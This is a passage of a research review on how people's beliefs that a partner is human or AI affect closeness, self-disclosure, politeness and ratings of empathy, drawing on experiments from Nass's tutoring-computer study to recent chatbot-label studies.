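Tobias Kleinert and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 492 participants, in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They adapted the Fast Friends procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. Students in Germany typed an answer to each question, then read their partner's answer. Some were given small-talk questions and others deep-talk questions, such as what their most treasured memory was or what they valued most in a friendship.

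The researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance and used a virtual waiting room and random pauses of 3 to 10 seconds to make the exchange look live. Half of the answers came from six students who had written them in a laboratory. The other half came from PaLM 2, a Google language model, which the researchers had asked in February 2024 to invent six students and answer as each of them. Everyone assigned the same partner therefore read the same answers, no matter how much they disclosed about themselves.

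In their second study, Kleinert and colleagues varied the label as well as the source for deep-talk conversations. It included 334 people, about half of them from the first study. Participants showed how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine drawings of two circles that overlapped more and more. The mean ratings were as follows, with the figures under the AI label worked out from the paper's averages and group sizes:

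| | Told the partner is human | Told the partner is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| **An AI really wrote the answers** | 4.48 | about 3.7 |
| **A human really wrote the answers** | 3.85 | about 3.7 |

Across both sources, the AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, a d of about 0.24. It also shortened what participants wrote from an average of 198 words to 182, an effect of almost the same size. Ho's first experiment had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect this small. Von der Pütten and colleagues, who found no reliable effect of belief on how much people said, would probably have missed it too.

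The label did not change the proportion of self-disclosing words. Kleinert and colleagues measured this with software that counts words about oneself ("I", "my"), emotions ("happy", "cry") and other people ("friend", "family"). These words made up 34.1% of the answers under both labels. Answers to a supposed AI were shorter, so they contained about 62 of these words on average, compared with about 68 in answers to a supposed human.

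Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people were less motivated to engage with an AI, so they wrote less and felt less close. People who wrote more did feel closer, but the correlation cannot show which came first. Much of the gap in closeness also seems to have existed before the personal questions began. Participants first rated their closeness after exchanging basic facts, such as name, age and field of study. The deep conversation that followed brought people closer to either partner, raising ratings by 1.21 for those who believed in a human and by 1.03 for those who believed in an AI. Subtracting these increases from the final ratings gives starting points of roughly 2.96 and 2.69, so more than half of the final difference of 0.45 was already there when people knew little about their partner except the label.

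### Why the invented students won

Surprisingly, with deep-talk questions, people who believed they were talking to a human felt closer after reading the AI's answers (top left cell of the table) than after reading a real student's. With small talk, the human answers scored higher (4.33 against 3.82), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Self-disclosing words made up 38% of the AI characters' deep-talk answers and 32% of the human ones, although the two sets did not differ reliably in length. Participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words, and they used slightly more themselves when replying to the AI's answers (34.8%) than to the human ones (33.3%). People tend to answer a disclosure with one of their own, which psychologists call reciprocity, and friendships usually deepen this way.

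The students in the laboratory expected another student in the same room to read their answers afterwards, which may have made them guarded about their feelings. A language model can invent a treasured memory without that risk. The researchers had also asked the students to spend no more than 90 seconds on each answer. The AI therefore outperformed people who were short of time and possibly embarrassed, and Kleinert and colleagues point out that humans who were trying to build a relationship might have done better.

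The deep-talk condition also had only six human and six AI partners. The correlation between a partner's self-disclosure and closeness therefore covers 164 participants but only 12 partners. The AI partners revealed more and were better liked, so anything else that set their answers apart, such as smoother writing or happier memories, would show a similar correlation. Reciprocity is a plausible explanation for the AI's success, but the experiment did not vary self-disclosure separately.

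Experiments that vary how much a virtual partner discloses about itself have had mixed results. In *People Like Virtual Counselors That Highly Disclose About Themselves*, users revealed moderately personal information more often to virtual counsellors that told them intimate things than to those that told them less. According to a review in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, one chatbot that disclosed things about itself encouraged users to share deeper thoughts over time, but another failed to create intimacy even with deep disclosures.

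Belief might explain some of the failures. A reader who knows that a program, not a student, wrote "I still miss my grandmother" knows it is fiction and has no reason to confide in return. The table seems to support this, because the AI label lowered closeness by about 0.7 points for the AI's answers and only about 0.2 for the human answers. However, the difference between these drops was not statistically significant (p = 0.155), so the data are compatible with the label reducing closeness equally for both. If people had stopped confiding in return once they knew about the AI, the share of self-disclosing words should also have fallen under that label, but it did not.

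### Sam and Chatbot D12

Some experiments change how human a partner seems without making anyone believe that it is human. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes one by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues. Each of 22 adults talked to two chatbots that followed the same script, which asked about health, work, social life and personal goals. The researchers introduced one chatbot as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant.

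People wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more to him, and found the conversation more comforting. They also credited him with more ability to feel and act. Yet most suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban concludes that people responded more strongly because of how Sam was introduced, not because they believed he was human. Reeves and Nass would have predicted something similar, since people seem to have responded to a social cue they had reason to disregard.

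The study's design could also explain the effect. Everyone met both partners, so participants could easily see what was being compared, and some may have behaved as they thought they should. They may also have tried harder for Sam than for "Chatbot D12" because a research assistant presumably needs the answers for his work. Testing a chatbot introduced as Sam, with no job and no claim to be human, would show how much of the effect came from the name alone. With only 22 participants, the results are tentative. Not all of them favour Sam, since people rated D12 as slightly friendlier and used more emotional language with it.

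An earlier study by Laban, George and colleagues (2020), *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, had participants talk to a person, a humanoid robot and a voice assistant without a body. Laban told Dolan that people in his previous work tended to disclose more to a human than to an artificial partner at a first meeting. These partners differed in their bodies and behaviour as well as in what people believed about them, so the greater disclosure to the human is not evidence of a label effect. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot* (2025) used software to group what people said in three such experiments by meaning, and found that the themes hardly depended on the partner. As with Kleinert's students, the partner seems to have affected how much people said more than what they talked about.

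### What counts as opening up

The experiments' results differ, but they don't necessarily conflict, because each team focused on something different. Gratch and colleagues measured fear and found people more open with a supposed computer. Kleinert and colleagues counted words and found people briefer with a supposed AI. Ho and her colleagues looked mainly at the benefits of talking and found no difference.

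Suppose that a man drinks a bottle of wine every evening. When his doctor asks about alcohol, he talks for two minutes about a stressful year, his worries about his family and the occasional glass with friends. When a program asks, he types "a bottle a night". The software that Kleinert and colleagues used would give the spoken answer a high score for self-disclosure and the typed answer a zero, because "a bottle a night" contains no word about himself, an emotion or another person. A human coder judging intimacy would probably score the typed answer higher, because it reveals the only thing he wanted to hide.

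Questionnaires have a different weakness. Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that theirs recorded how inclined people felt to disclose, not what they disclosed. A man might feel at ease with the program and still not mention how much wine he drinks, perhaps because he expects his doctor to read the transcript. He might also be terrified of his doctor and tell her everything because he wants to get well.

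People who believe their partner is a machine may fear judgment less, which matters mainly when they have something to hide. They may also make less effort for the partner's sake, which matters on almost any subject. They would then admit more about drinking but give shorter answers about treasured memories. This would reconcile most of the results, since Gratch and colleagues asked about symptoms and told one group that somebody was watching, whereas Kleinert's and Warren-Smith's participants mostly answered questions that involved little to be ashamed of. However, this explanation was formed after the results were known, and the experiments also differed in medium, instructions and the quality of the machine.

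Two further studies are consistent with the claim about fear. In *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants’ verbal self-disclosure*, Kang and Gratch found that socially anxious people revealed more to a virtual human than to a real person on video, while less anxious people did not. In *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews*, people reported more sex-related symptoms to a virtual agent than to a psychologist. Both studies changed the partner as well as what people believed about it, so they don't isolate the effect of belief.

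*Digital Confessions* fits less well with the idea that a machine partner removes the fear of judgment. In this experiment, 286 people talked to either a human or a chatbot, and the partner showed either little or a lot of empathy. If the idea is right, people should have told the chatbot more intimate things, but they reported no difference in how intimate their disclosures were. These self-reports may be inaccurate, because people who feel safe with a chatbot may not notice that they have told it anything intimate. Independent coders who did not know which partner each person had could have checked this.

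## Experiments on politeness towards computers

People hide their drinking to protect their own image, but they also hide their real opinions to protect others, for example by praising a friend's terrible singing. Someone who doesn't care what a program thinks of him might still be considerate towards it, so experiments on self-disclosure cannot show whether people are polite to machines.

Politeness can mean courteous wording, such as "please", "thank you" and full sentences, or softened criticism, which is giving a kinder verdict than one really holds because the party being judged is the one asking. Reeves and Nass illustrate softened criticism with Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask people how he was doing. A voter might tell Koch that he was doing splendidly, then tell a newspaper's pollster that same evening that he was not. The two kinds of politeness need not go together,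 since a customer could thank a chatbot warmly and still give it two stars out of five.

### The tutor that asked for its own marks

In the classic experiment on softened criticism, a computer asked people to rate its own performance. Clifford Nass and his colleagues first reported it in 1994, and Nass, Moon and Carney described the full procedure in 1999. The participants were thirty Stanford undergraduates, all with plenty of experience with e-mail and word processing. According to Heyselaar, the researchers tried to keep the computer from seeming human. It showed no faces, made no sounds, and called itself "this computer" instead of "I".

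Each student first read 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and marked how much they already knew about each. The researchers said that the program would choose facts to suit the student's knowledge, but everyone saw the same ones. The program then set a test of 12 multiple-choice questions and afterwards told every student that they had got the same 8 right. It also praised its own teaching after each question, so it was clear that a favorable rating would be the polite one.

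Finally, the students rated the session on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful", "fair" and "friendly". Ten did this on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer elsewhere, and ten on paper. Students who used the tutoring computer averaged 5.6 on an index combining all the adjectives, while those who used the other computer averaged 4.5. The reported test statistic implies a d of about 1.6, which is very large for a psychology experiment. If the true d were 1.6, a random student using the tutoring computer would give a higher rating than a random student using the other computer about 87% of the time.

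Ratings also varied less when people gave them on the tutoring computer. The average standard deviation of an adjective's ratings was 2.0 there and 2.5 on the other computer. Nass and his colleagues had predicted this, because polite answers are more alike than honest ones. Reeves and Nass describe further experiments in which people gave less favourable and more varied answers on paper than on the tutoring computer. Replacing the text with a recorded human voice did not make people more polite.

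Reeves and Nass rejected the possibility that the students were sparing the programmer's feelings. No participant said they had thought about the programmer. Those who used two computers also assumed that the same person had programmed both, so consideration for that person should have softened their answers on either machine.

The first reason fits badly with Reeves and Nass's own theory that people are unaware of their social responses to machines. If the theory is right, a participant's denial of thinking about the programmer proves little. The second reason is better, though a student might still feel that an answer typed into the tutoring program reaches its author more directly than one typed elsewhere. Sundar and Nass's later experiment is stronger evidence against this explanation than either reason, because people responded differently when told they were dealing with the programmer.

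The 1999 experiment had no human tutor, and all the students knew they were dealing with a machine. Even if the result is sound, it shows only that people are somewhat polite to a computer, and they could still be far more polite to a person.

### Two failures and some mixed results

In 2022, Heyselaar followed the original script but left out the paper form. She tested 132 people, mostly in their early twenties, recruited through a Dutch university. The average rating was 5.7 on both the tutoring computer and the other one, and the answers varied by about the same amount. The result is compatible with a true d between about −0.4 and 0.3, which allows for a small politeness effect but not one close to the size of the original.

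Both of Heyselaar's groups gave about the same rating as the original students who were supposedly being polite. She suggests that people may have been polite on both computers because they now tend to assume that all computers are connected. A paper form could have helped to check this, because people who were flattering both computers should have given lower ratings on paper.

FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 1999 study and records it as failed. In that attempt, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tested 107 students at a German military university, using a humanoid robot called Pepper. A hidden operator had Pepper chat with each student for about 90 seconds on topics such as pets and favourite colours. Pepper also mentioned a plan to paint the bare laboratory walls glitter-pink. Then either Pepper, a different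 robot or a tablet read out questions about how likeable Pepper was and how good the conversation had been, and the student answered aloud.

The table compares how people rated a machine when the questions came from that machine and when they came from another, similar one. The studies use different scales, so only the last column can be compared across them.

| | The machine asks about itself | Another machine asks | d |
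|---|---|---|---|
| **Original experiment (20 people)** | 5.6 | 4.5 | about 1.6 |
| **Heyselaar (132 people)** | 5.7 | 5.7 | −0.03 |
| **Leichtmann and Nitsch, likeability (72 people)** | 3.05 | 2.78 | 0.41 |
| **Leichtmann and Nitsch, conversation (72 people)** | 4.16 | 4.13 | 0.07 |

Students rated Pepper as somewhat more likeable when Pepper asked for the ratings than when the other robot did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students asked by the tablet, which should have inspired the least politeness, gave slightly higher ratings than those asked by Pepper for both likeability (3.09) and the conversation (4.36). With about 36 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Students rated the conversation above 4 out of 5 on average, so they may have had little criticism to soften.

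Experiments with other devices gave mixed results. Carolus and colleagues (2018) had 108 people evaluate a smartphone they had just used. Their ratings were almost the same whether they answered on that phone or on another one supplied by the researchers, but those who answered on their own phones gave harsher ratings (d = 0.57). Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula (2010) found that people's ratings did not depend reliably on which computer collected them, but did depend on which website did (d = 0.49). Heyselaar counts both studies as support for the social-actors view, but neither found a reliable difference between one machine and another, which is the comparison closest to the original experiment.

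### Habituation or a weak effect

Heyselaar thinks people have got used to computers. In the early 1990s, students might have typed essays on a computer every day without using one that taught them and commented on its own performance. She argues that people respond socially to a machine only while it is new. In support, she cites research in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching but lost this advantage after three weeks. In another study, people liked a chatbot less with each conversation. These studies show enthusiasm wearing off, which may not be the same as no longer being polite to a machine.

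Her account also doesn't make clear which machines count as new. She explains people's social responses to a lost robot that asked for help in 2016 by treating it as new technology, and the lack of such responses in a 2021 study by treating robots as no longer new. Yet elsewhere she lists robots among today's emerging technologies. Newness could explain almost any result if researchers decide which machines are new after seeing how people responded.

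Some early experiments also found little effect. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger (2003) added humanlike touches, such as pictures and voices, to web and telephone surveys in three experiments, each with more than 1,000 people. These touches had almost no effect on people's tendency to give answers that made them look good. The experiments measured this impression management rather than politeness to the machine, but the social-actors theory predicts an effect on both. If habituation explains the result, people must have become habituated within about a decade of the first politeness experiment.

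The original effect may instead have been small or absent all along. With ten people in each group, a difference must be at least about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect was 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in ten, and the estimate would then be at least three times too large. If researchers publish significant results more readily than failures, a small effect will look large in published studies and shrink when others repeat the experiment with more people.

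Nass and his colleagues found politeness in several experiments, which makes a chance result less likely. But those experiments came from one research group, and at least some were very small. Reeves and Nass point out that in one experiment with 22 people, the tutoring computer scored higher on 20 of 22 adjectives. That is weaker evidence than 20 separate confirmations would be, because someone who calls a tutor "friendly" will probably also call it "likable".

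A weak or absent effect is the simpler explanation, because it explains both the early and the recent failures. Habituation may still have reduced a small effect further. Researchers could test for habituation by deciding in advance which machine counts as familiar and which as unfamiliar, then having people evaluate both in the same experiment.

### One script, two descriptions

*Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003) found a large difference between how people behaved towards a supposed computer and towards a supposed human. It too studied students at Stanford. If people had treated computers like people until the novelty wore off, an experiment this old should have found little difference.

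The 130 participants imagined that they had survived a plane crash in the desert, and ranked 12 items, such as a mirror and a litre of water, by importance for survival. They then discussed the items one at a time by typing to a partner. The researchers told some participants that the partner was a computer program, and others that it was a student in the next room. Everyone actually received replies from the same script, with arguments for moving each item up or down.

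| | Told the partner is a program | Told the partner is a student |
|---|---|---|
| **Words per comment** | 27.9 | 34.9 |
| **Seconds spent per comment** | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| **Social remarks per conversation** | 2.8 | 11.9 |

Participants who believed their partner was human wrote 25% more words per comment (d ≈ 0.55). Kleinert and colleagues' German students also wrote more to a supposed human, but the effect was less than half as large. The last row of the table counts remarks that dealt with the partner as well as the task, such as compliments, agreement, advice, personal admissions and sarcasm. Two coders who did not know what participants had been told read the transcripts and correctly guessed 79% of the time whether a participant believed the partner was a human or a machine.

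People were sometimes more hostile, as well as nicer, to a partner they believed was human. The script was bossy ("Put it higher") for half of the participants and deferential for the other half. Assertive participants with a bossy partner they believed was a student made nearly three hostile remarks on average, while most other groups made fewer than one. When the same bossy words came from a supposed program, assertive participants stayed calm. People seem to care more about where they stand with a partner they believe is human, and they may show it through courtesy or anger.

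The fourfold difference in social remarks probably overstates how much the belief matters in general. The coders first guessed which partner each person had, then listed the kinds of remark that had guided their guesses and counted those remarks in the same transcripts. This procedure favours the remarks that differ most. Some of the difference may also come from the task. A student in the next room has his own ranking to improve, so it makes sense to advise him to move the water up, whereas a program may not need the advice.

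Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found a similar pattern in interviews. When the interviewer was described as human rather than as a computer, participants deferred more and tried harder to engage or appease the interviewer. Together with the desert experiment, this suggests that people gave machines less social attention than humans well before chatbots were common. These results do not refute the claim that people softened their criticism of computers, because neither experiment asked participants to give a computer their opinion of it.

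### Messages to human agents and to chatbots

*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared recent messages that users sent to human service agents with messages that users sent to chatbots they knew were language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, scored each message from 1 to 5 on six features. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality, 5.3% higher for grammar, and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The two sets of messages did not differ reliably in how informative, clear or emotional they were.

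Zhang and Yu do not publish the scores, and percentage differences are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1. If messages to chatbots averaged 2.0 for politeness, messages to humans would have averaged about 2.3. If the chatbot average was 3.0, the human average would have been about 3.4, and either difference is modest. Politeness and formality also share a single score, so a stiff message may score as high as a kind one. Zhang and Yu describe messages to chatbots as shorter too, but they did not measure length.

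The comparison cannot show that belief caused the difference, because the partners really were different and people were not randomly assigned to them. People may have brought different problems to each, such as simple requests to the chatbot and delicate ones to a person. An earlier study that Zhang and Yu summarise comes closer to isolating the effect of belief. It looked at chat services that combined humans and software, and either disclosed or concealed the human involvement. Users who knew about the humans wrote more words per message and more complex sentences, mainly because they cared about the impression they made.

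Some aspects of people's writing stay the same when they write to a machine. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied whether people pick up their partner's vocabulary, a habit that is largely unconscious. She scored how much more often people use a type of word right after their partner has used it than they do in general. For instance, someone who uses words like "not" in 20% of their messages, but in 28% of those that follow a message containing one, scores 0.08.

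People talking to ChatGPT in English echoed the chatbot about as much as people echo one another. Their echoing scores averaged 0.035 across several types of small words, such as pronouns and articles, compared with 0.036 for people talking to each other in everyday conversations and about 0.02 in technical-support chats. For nouns, the ChatGPT users scored 0.14, and people in the other two settings scored between 0.10 and 0.13. ChatGPT echoed its users far more, scoring 0.44 for nouns.

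Blevins's result is compatible with Zhang and Yu's. Writing "please" or correcting a typo takes some thought, whereas people repeat a partner's small words without noticing. Blascovich's threshold model predicts that belief affects deliberate responses more than automatic ones. Blevins suggests that people start echoing a machine as they would a person once its language is coherent enough. But her conversations differ in topic and purpose as well as partner type, so similar averages could hide an effect of the partner.

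People may be polite to a chatbot because they hope for better answers, so courteous wording does not show that they regard it as a social partner. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) instructed people to respond to ChatGPT's drafts either neutrally or with a particular emotion, then ask for improvements. Raters who did not know the instructions scored the improvement at 3.70 out of 5 after praise, 3.53 after anger and 2.84 after neutral requests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, finds no stable relationship between a user's tone and a model's performance. But users who believe that courtesy improves answers have a practical reason to be polite, even if it does not.

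### A chatbot that asks for its own rating

A chatbot that ends a conversation with "How did I do?" puts its user in the same position as the students in the 1999 experiment. If the original effect holds, the user will rate it higher than they would on a separate form. Ratings would also cluster near the top of the scale, making it harder for the company to tell a mediocre answer from a good one.

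No published experiment appears to have tested this with a chatbot based on a language model. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the social-actors theory will apply to such chatbots because they are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. They may not stay new for long, since ChatGPT already has more than 800 million weekly users, according to Bernays and colleagues. The point about social cues is more plausible, because a chatbot says "I", apologises and thanks people, all of which Nass and his colleagues deliberately kept out of their program. Users may also hesitate to criticise a chatbot whose help they still need. But Pepper gave strong social cues too, and people did not reliably rate it higher when it asked for the ratings itself.

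A good test would give everyone the same mediocre answers, since people have no criticism to soften when the answers are excellent. It would then randomly vary whether the same chatbot, a different chatbot or a plain form asked for the rating. The test would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two of the groups.

Experiments on politeness towards computers should also vary who participants think will read the rating. Leichtmann and Nitsch asked their students whether they had thought of "the human behind the machine" during the evaluation, and the average answer was 3.3 on a five-point scale. A user who gives a chatbot four stars instead of two may be sparing its developers' feelings. If so, users should give lower ratings when told that only a program will see them, even if the chatbot asks the question in the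 same words.

Companies could collect ratings through a separate form, though it is unclear how separate it must be. In Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula's study, participants' responses depended on which website the questions appeared on, not which computer, so moving the rating question to another device may make little difference if the form still carries the chatbot's name.

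## Identical texts under different labels

People who see a chatbot's name on a feedback form know whose answers they are judging. This alone could change their ratings, even if they feel no need to be polite. To measure the effect, researchers show everyone the same text and randomly label it as written by a human or an AI, as Ruben and colleagues did with the replies from the medical forum.

Comparing two labels cannot show which label caused a difference in ratings. If readers give a text 3.6 under an AI label and 3.9 under a human one, the AI label may have lowered the rating or the human label may have raised it. A third group that sees no label can help settle this, although its members will still guess who or what wrote the text.

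### Sympathy for real troubles

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complicated situation in their lives. One mother was wondering whether to send her son to live with his father. Either another participant or Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot, then wrote a reply of similar length. Bing Chat wrote to the mother, "You are not a failure as a mom". When the participants came back to read their replies, the researchers told some that a person had written the reply and others that Bing Chat had, regardless of who had actually written it.

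A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reran the analysis on the public data from 455 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, people felt 0.57 points more heard by Bing Chat's replies than by human ones. But they felt 0.68 points less heard when they believed Bing Chat had written the reply (d = 0.49). The AI label lowered the ratings of human and AI replies by the same amount. The effects of wording and label roughly cancelled out, so an honestly labelled AI reply scored about the same as an honestly labelled human one.

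The label affected people's opinion of the reply more clearly than it affected their mood. It made a statistically significant difference to only two of eleven measures of emotion, how ambivalent and how "creeped out" people felt, and with so many tests either result could be due to chance.

In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) did find an effect on mood, with a much larger sample of 6,282 people across nine studies. AI wrote every reply. People who believed a human had written theirs rated it as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions.

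In Study 1a, Rubin and colleagues told participants that their partner was either an AI or another participant. Participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read the reply. Those who believed their partner was human rated the reply as more empathic (d = 0.34). In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated the study as a class project with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhao recruited 348 people and kept 272, excluding the rest mainly for failing an attention check. According to the statistical output, the reply's average empathy rating was 9.15 out of 10 under the human label and 8.46 under the AI label (d = 0.47). This effect is larger than the original, but a sample of this size could easily produce it if the true value were 0.34.

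Participants in both versions learned about their supposed partner before they wrote. People who expect an AI to read their story may tell it more briefly, as Kleinert's students did, and a shorter story could get a vaguer reply, so the replies may have differed a little between the labels. Yin and her colleagues avoided this by adding the label after the reply was written, and their effect was at least as large, so shorter stories probably explain little of the difference.

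### ChatGPT against crisis-line volunteers

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) tested whether readers would still rate ChatGPT's replies above those of good human writers once they knew who had written each one. Participants read short accounts of happy and sad experiences, each with one reply by ChatGPT and one by a human. Some saw accurate labels showing who had written each reply, and others saw no labels.

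In one experiment, the human replies came from five people whom the researchers had chosen from a group of ten for their compassionate writing. Readers who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's replies 0.65 points more compassionate on a five-point scale. The difference was 0.27 points among readers who saw the labels. In the next experiment, trained crisis line volunteers wrote the human replies, and ChatGPT's lead was 0.83 points without labels and 0.38 with them. In both experiments, the labels reduced ChatGPT's lead by more than half but did not eliminate it.

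The readers also chose the reply they thought was better in each pair. They picked ChatGPT's reply over the crisis volunteer's 74% of the time without labels and 62% of the time with them. Raters make the same kind of choice when they produce preference data, but usually between two AI responses.

ChatGPT's replies seem to appeal to readers because they reliably include a few things that people include only sometimes. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* examined 3,265 replies by six models and 1,290 by humans. It found that between 83% and 90% of the AI replies in its main sample fit a single template, made of moves such as validating someone's feelings and paraphrasing what they said. The human replies were more varied.

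ChatGPT's win over the volunteers is less impressive because of how the test was set up. The volunteers normally help callers by telephone, where they can listen and ask questions, but here they had to write a single message about an invented situation. The judges were bystanders who needed no comfort themselves. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, a critical article, points out that claims that AI is more empathetic than people rest on experiments like this one, which use short passages and third-party raters.

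### Medical and relationship advice

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 1,050 people four short exchanges between a patient and an online medical service, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the answers, and a physician had edited and expanded them. A third of the participants read that the answers came from a physician, a third that they came from an AI, and a third read the true description, that a physician and an AI had worked together.

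Readers rated the answers as more empathic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) under the physician's label than under the AI label, but equally easy to understand. The study had a 95% chance of detecting an effect about as large as those on empathy and reliability, so the label probably had a smaller effect on ease of understanding, if any. Readers rated the answers no higher under the joint label than under the AI label on any of the three measures, so they evidently did not treat the physician's involvement as a safeguard.

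Reis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a representative British sample of 1,230 people, and the three ratings showed the same pattern. Participants also said they were less willing to follow advice labelled as involving AI (d of at least 0.31). They could then save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers, and 19.3% did so under the physician's label, compared with 18.5% under the AI label. If the label had affected this decision as strongly as it affected stated willingness, only about 12% would have saved the link to the AI service, and the data make so large a drop unlikely. But saving a link doesn't require following the advice, and people may be curious about a tool whose advice they would not follow.

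In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) report almost no penalty for AI. They used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4, choosing the texts that earlier readers had thought most human. Each participant rated five texts, all under the same label or all without one. The table shows the mean ratings of overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, in their first experiment.

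| | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 really wrote it** | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |
| **A person really wrote it** | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |

GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice under every label, even when GPT-4's was labelled as AI and the human advice as human. Festor and colleagues conclude that the label had no significant effect. That conclusion depends on their strict threshold of p < 0.01, since the p-value for quality was 0.038. Average ratings for quality and for three kinds of empathy were all lower under the AI label than under the human one, whether GPT-4 or a person had written the text. The gaps averaged about 0.14 points, so the results fit a small penalty for the AI label better than none.

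The unlabelled texts scored almost as high as those with a human label, which suggests that the AI label lowers ratings more than the human label raises them. But readers who saw no label may have assumed that a person wrote the texts, especially as the researchers had selected ones that seemed human. The comparison also excludes 288 of the 931 participants, who could not correctly recall what the instructions had told them about the author. If the three groups began at about the same size, this removed roughly half of those who had seen no label.

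In their second experiment, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. Fewer people failed the check (103 out of 616), and the label now had a clear effect on ratings of overall quality (d = 0.26). It also affected ratings of emotional empathy, or whether the author seemed to have had similar feelings or experiences. The paper gives d = 0.21 for this effect, but its means and standard deviations imply about 0.28. GPT-4's advice again scored higher than people's for quality, by 0.59 points, about twice the effect of the label. An experiment can evidently miss a penalty for the AI label if participants hardly notice the label.

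### Which ratings fall

The next table shows how much higher people rated a text when they believed a human had written it. The figures for accuracy and connection come from the means and standard deviations in the Korean reanalysis.

| | What people rated | Advantage of the human label (d) |
|---|---|---|
| **Yin and colleagues** | How accurately the reply reflected what they had said | 0.22 |
| | How heard they felt | 0.49 |
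| | How connected they felt to the writer | 0.56 |
| **Rubin and colleagues, study 1a** | Empathy | 0.34 |
| **Zhao** | Empathy | 0.47 |
| **Reis and colleagues, first study** | Ease of understanding | about 0 |
| | Empathy | 0.27 |
| | Reliability | 0.28 |
| **Festor and colleagues, second experiment** | Overall quality | 0.26 |
| | Emotional empathy | 0.28 |

The label matters least for qualities that readers can check themselves, such as whether an answer is easy to follow or, for the mother who described her son, whether the reply got her story right. She cannot tell from the words whether the writer cares about her, and most patients cannot tell whether medical advice is sound, so knowing who wrote the text gives them information they would otherwise lack.

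Zhao's results also fit this explanation. The label had a significant effect on how much people thought the writer shared their feelings and cared about them, but not on how well they thought the writer understood them (p = 0.078). This is only weak support, because a significant effect on one rating and a non-significant effect on another do not prove that the effects differ. Comprehensibility could be a special case, because simple medical answers may be so clear that no label could make them seem unclear.

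The effects tend to be larger when people receive a reply to their own troubles (0.34 to 0.49 for empathy and feeling heard) than when they imagine being someone else (0.21 to 0.28). A person in distress may care more about whether anyone is really listening. But the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure, including their scales, their models and how prominently they displayed the label. If the pattern is real, experiments with bystanders underestimate how much the label matters to people who want comfort.

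### Headlines, stories and general advice

In Altay and Gilardi (2024), *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, 4,976 people in the United States and Britain judged news headlines, where sympathy is not at issue. An AI label lowered their belief in a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. According to Altay and Gilardi, readers were sceptical because they assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines without human help, not because they took "AI-generated" to mean "false".

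This explanation implies that telling readers that a human was involved should restore their trust, but in the medical experiments the joint label scored as low as the AI label. Patients may have suspected that the physician had only approved what the AI wrote, or they may have wanted a doctor's full attention.

A person's reply may also seem less empathic if readers think AI helped write it. Rubin and colleagues found that people rated supposedly human replies as less empathic when they suspected AI had helped, and Zhao found a similar tendency that was not statistically significant. Neither study assigned the suspicion at random, so readers may have suspected AI because the reply seemed cold. The medical experiments by Reis and colleagues are more informative because they randomly assigned who was told that AI had been involved, and those people gave lower empathy ratings.

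Festor and colleagues describe an experiment by Osborne and Bailey (2025) on advice about topics such as travel, money and relationships. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as better, more effective and more authentic than people's. They preferred it even on topics where they had said beforehand that they would prefer a human's advice. Knowing that ChatGPT had written the advice reduced this preference.

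In a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, which Festor and colleagues also summarise, readers found human-written stories more empathic than AI-written ones, regardless of who they believed had written them. AI's usual advantage in wording therefore does not extend to every kind of text. A template that works for a message of sympathy may be tiresome in a story, where readers do not want the narrator to validate everyone's feelings.

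People can also think less of an author without thinking less of the text. According to the title of a 2023 paper by Böhm and colleagues, people think less of generative AI's competence but not of its advice on social and personal problems. Whether an AI label lowers ratings may therefore depend on whether participants rate the author's competence or the quality of the advice.

### Dislike, effort or insincerity

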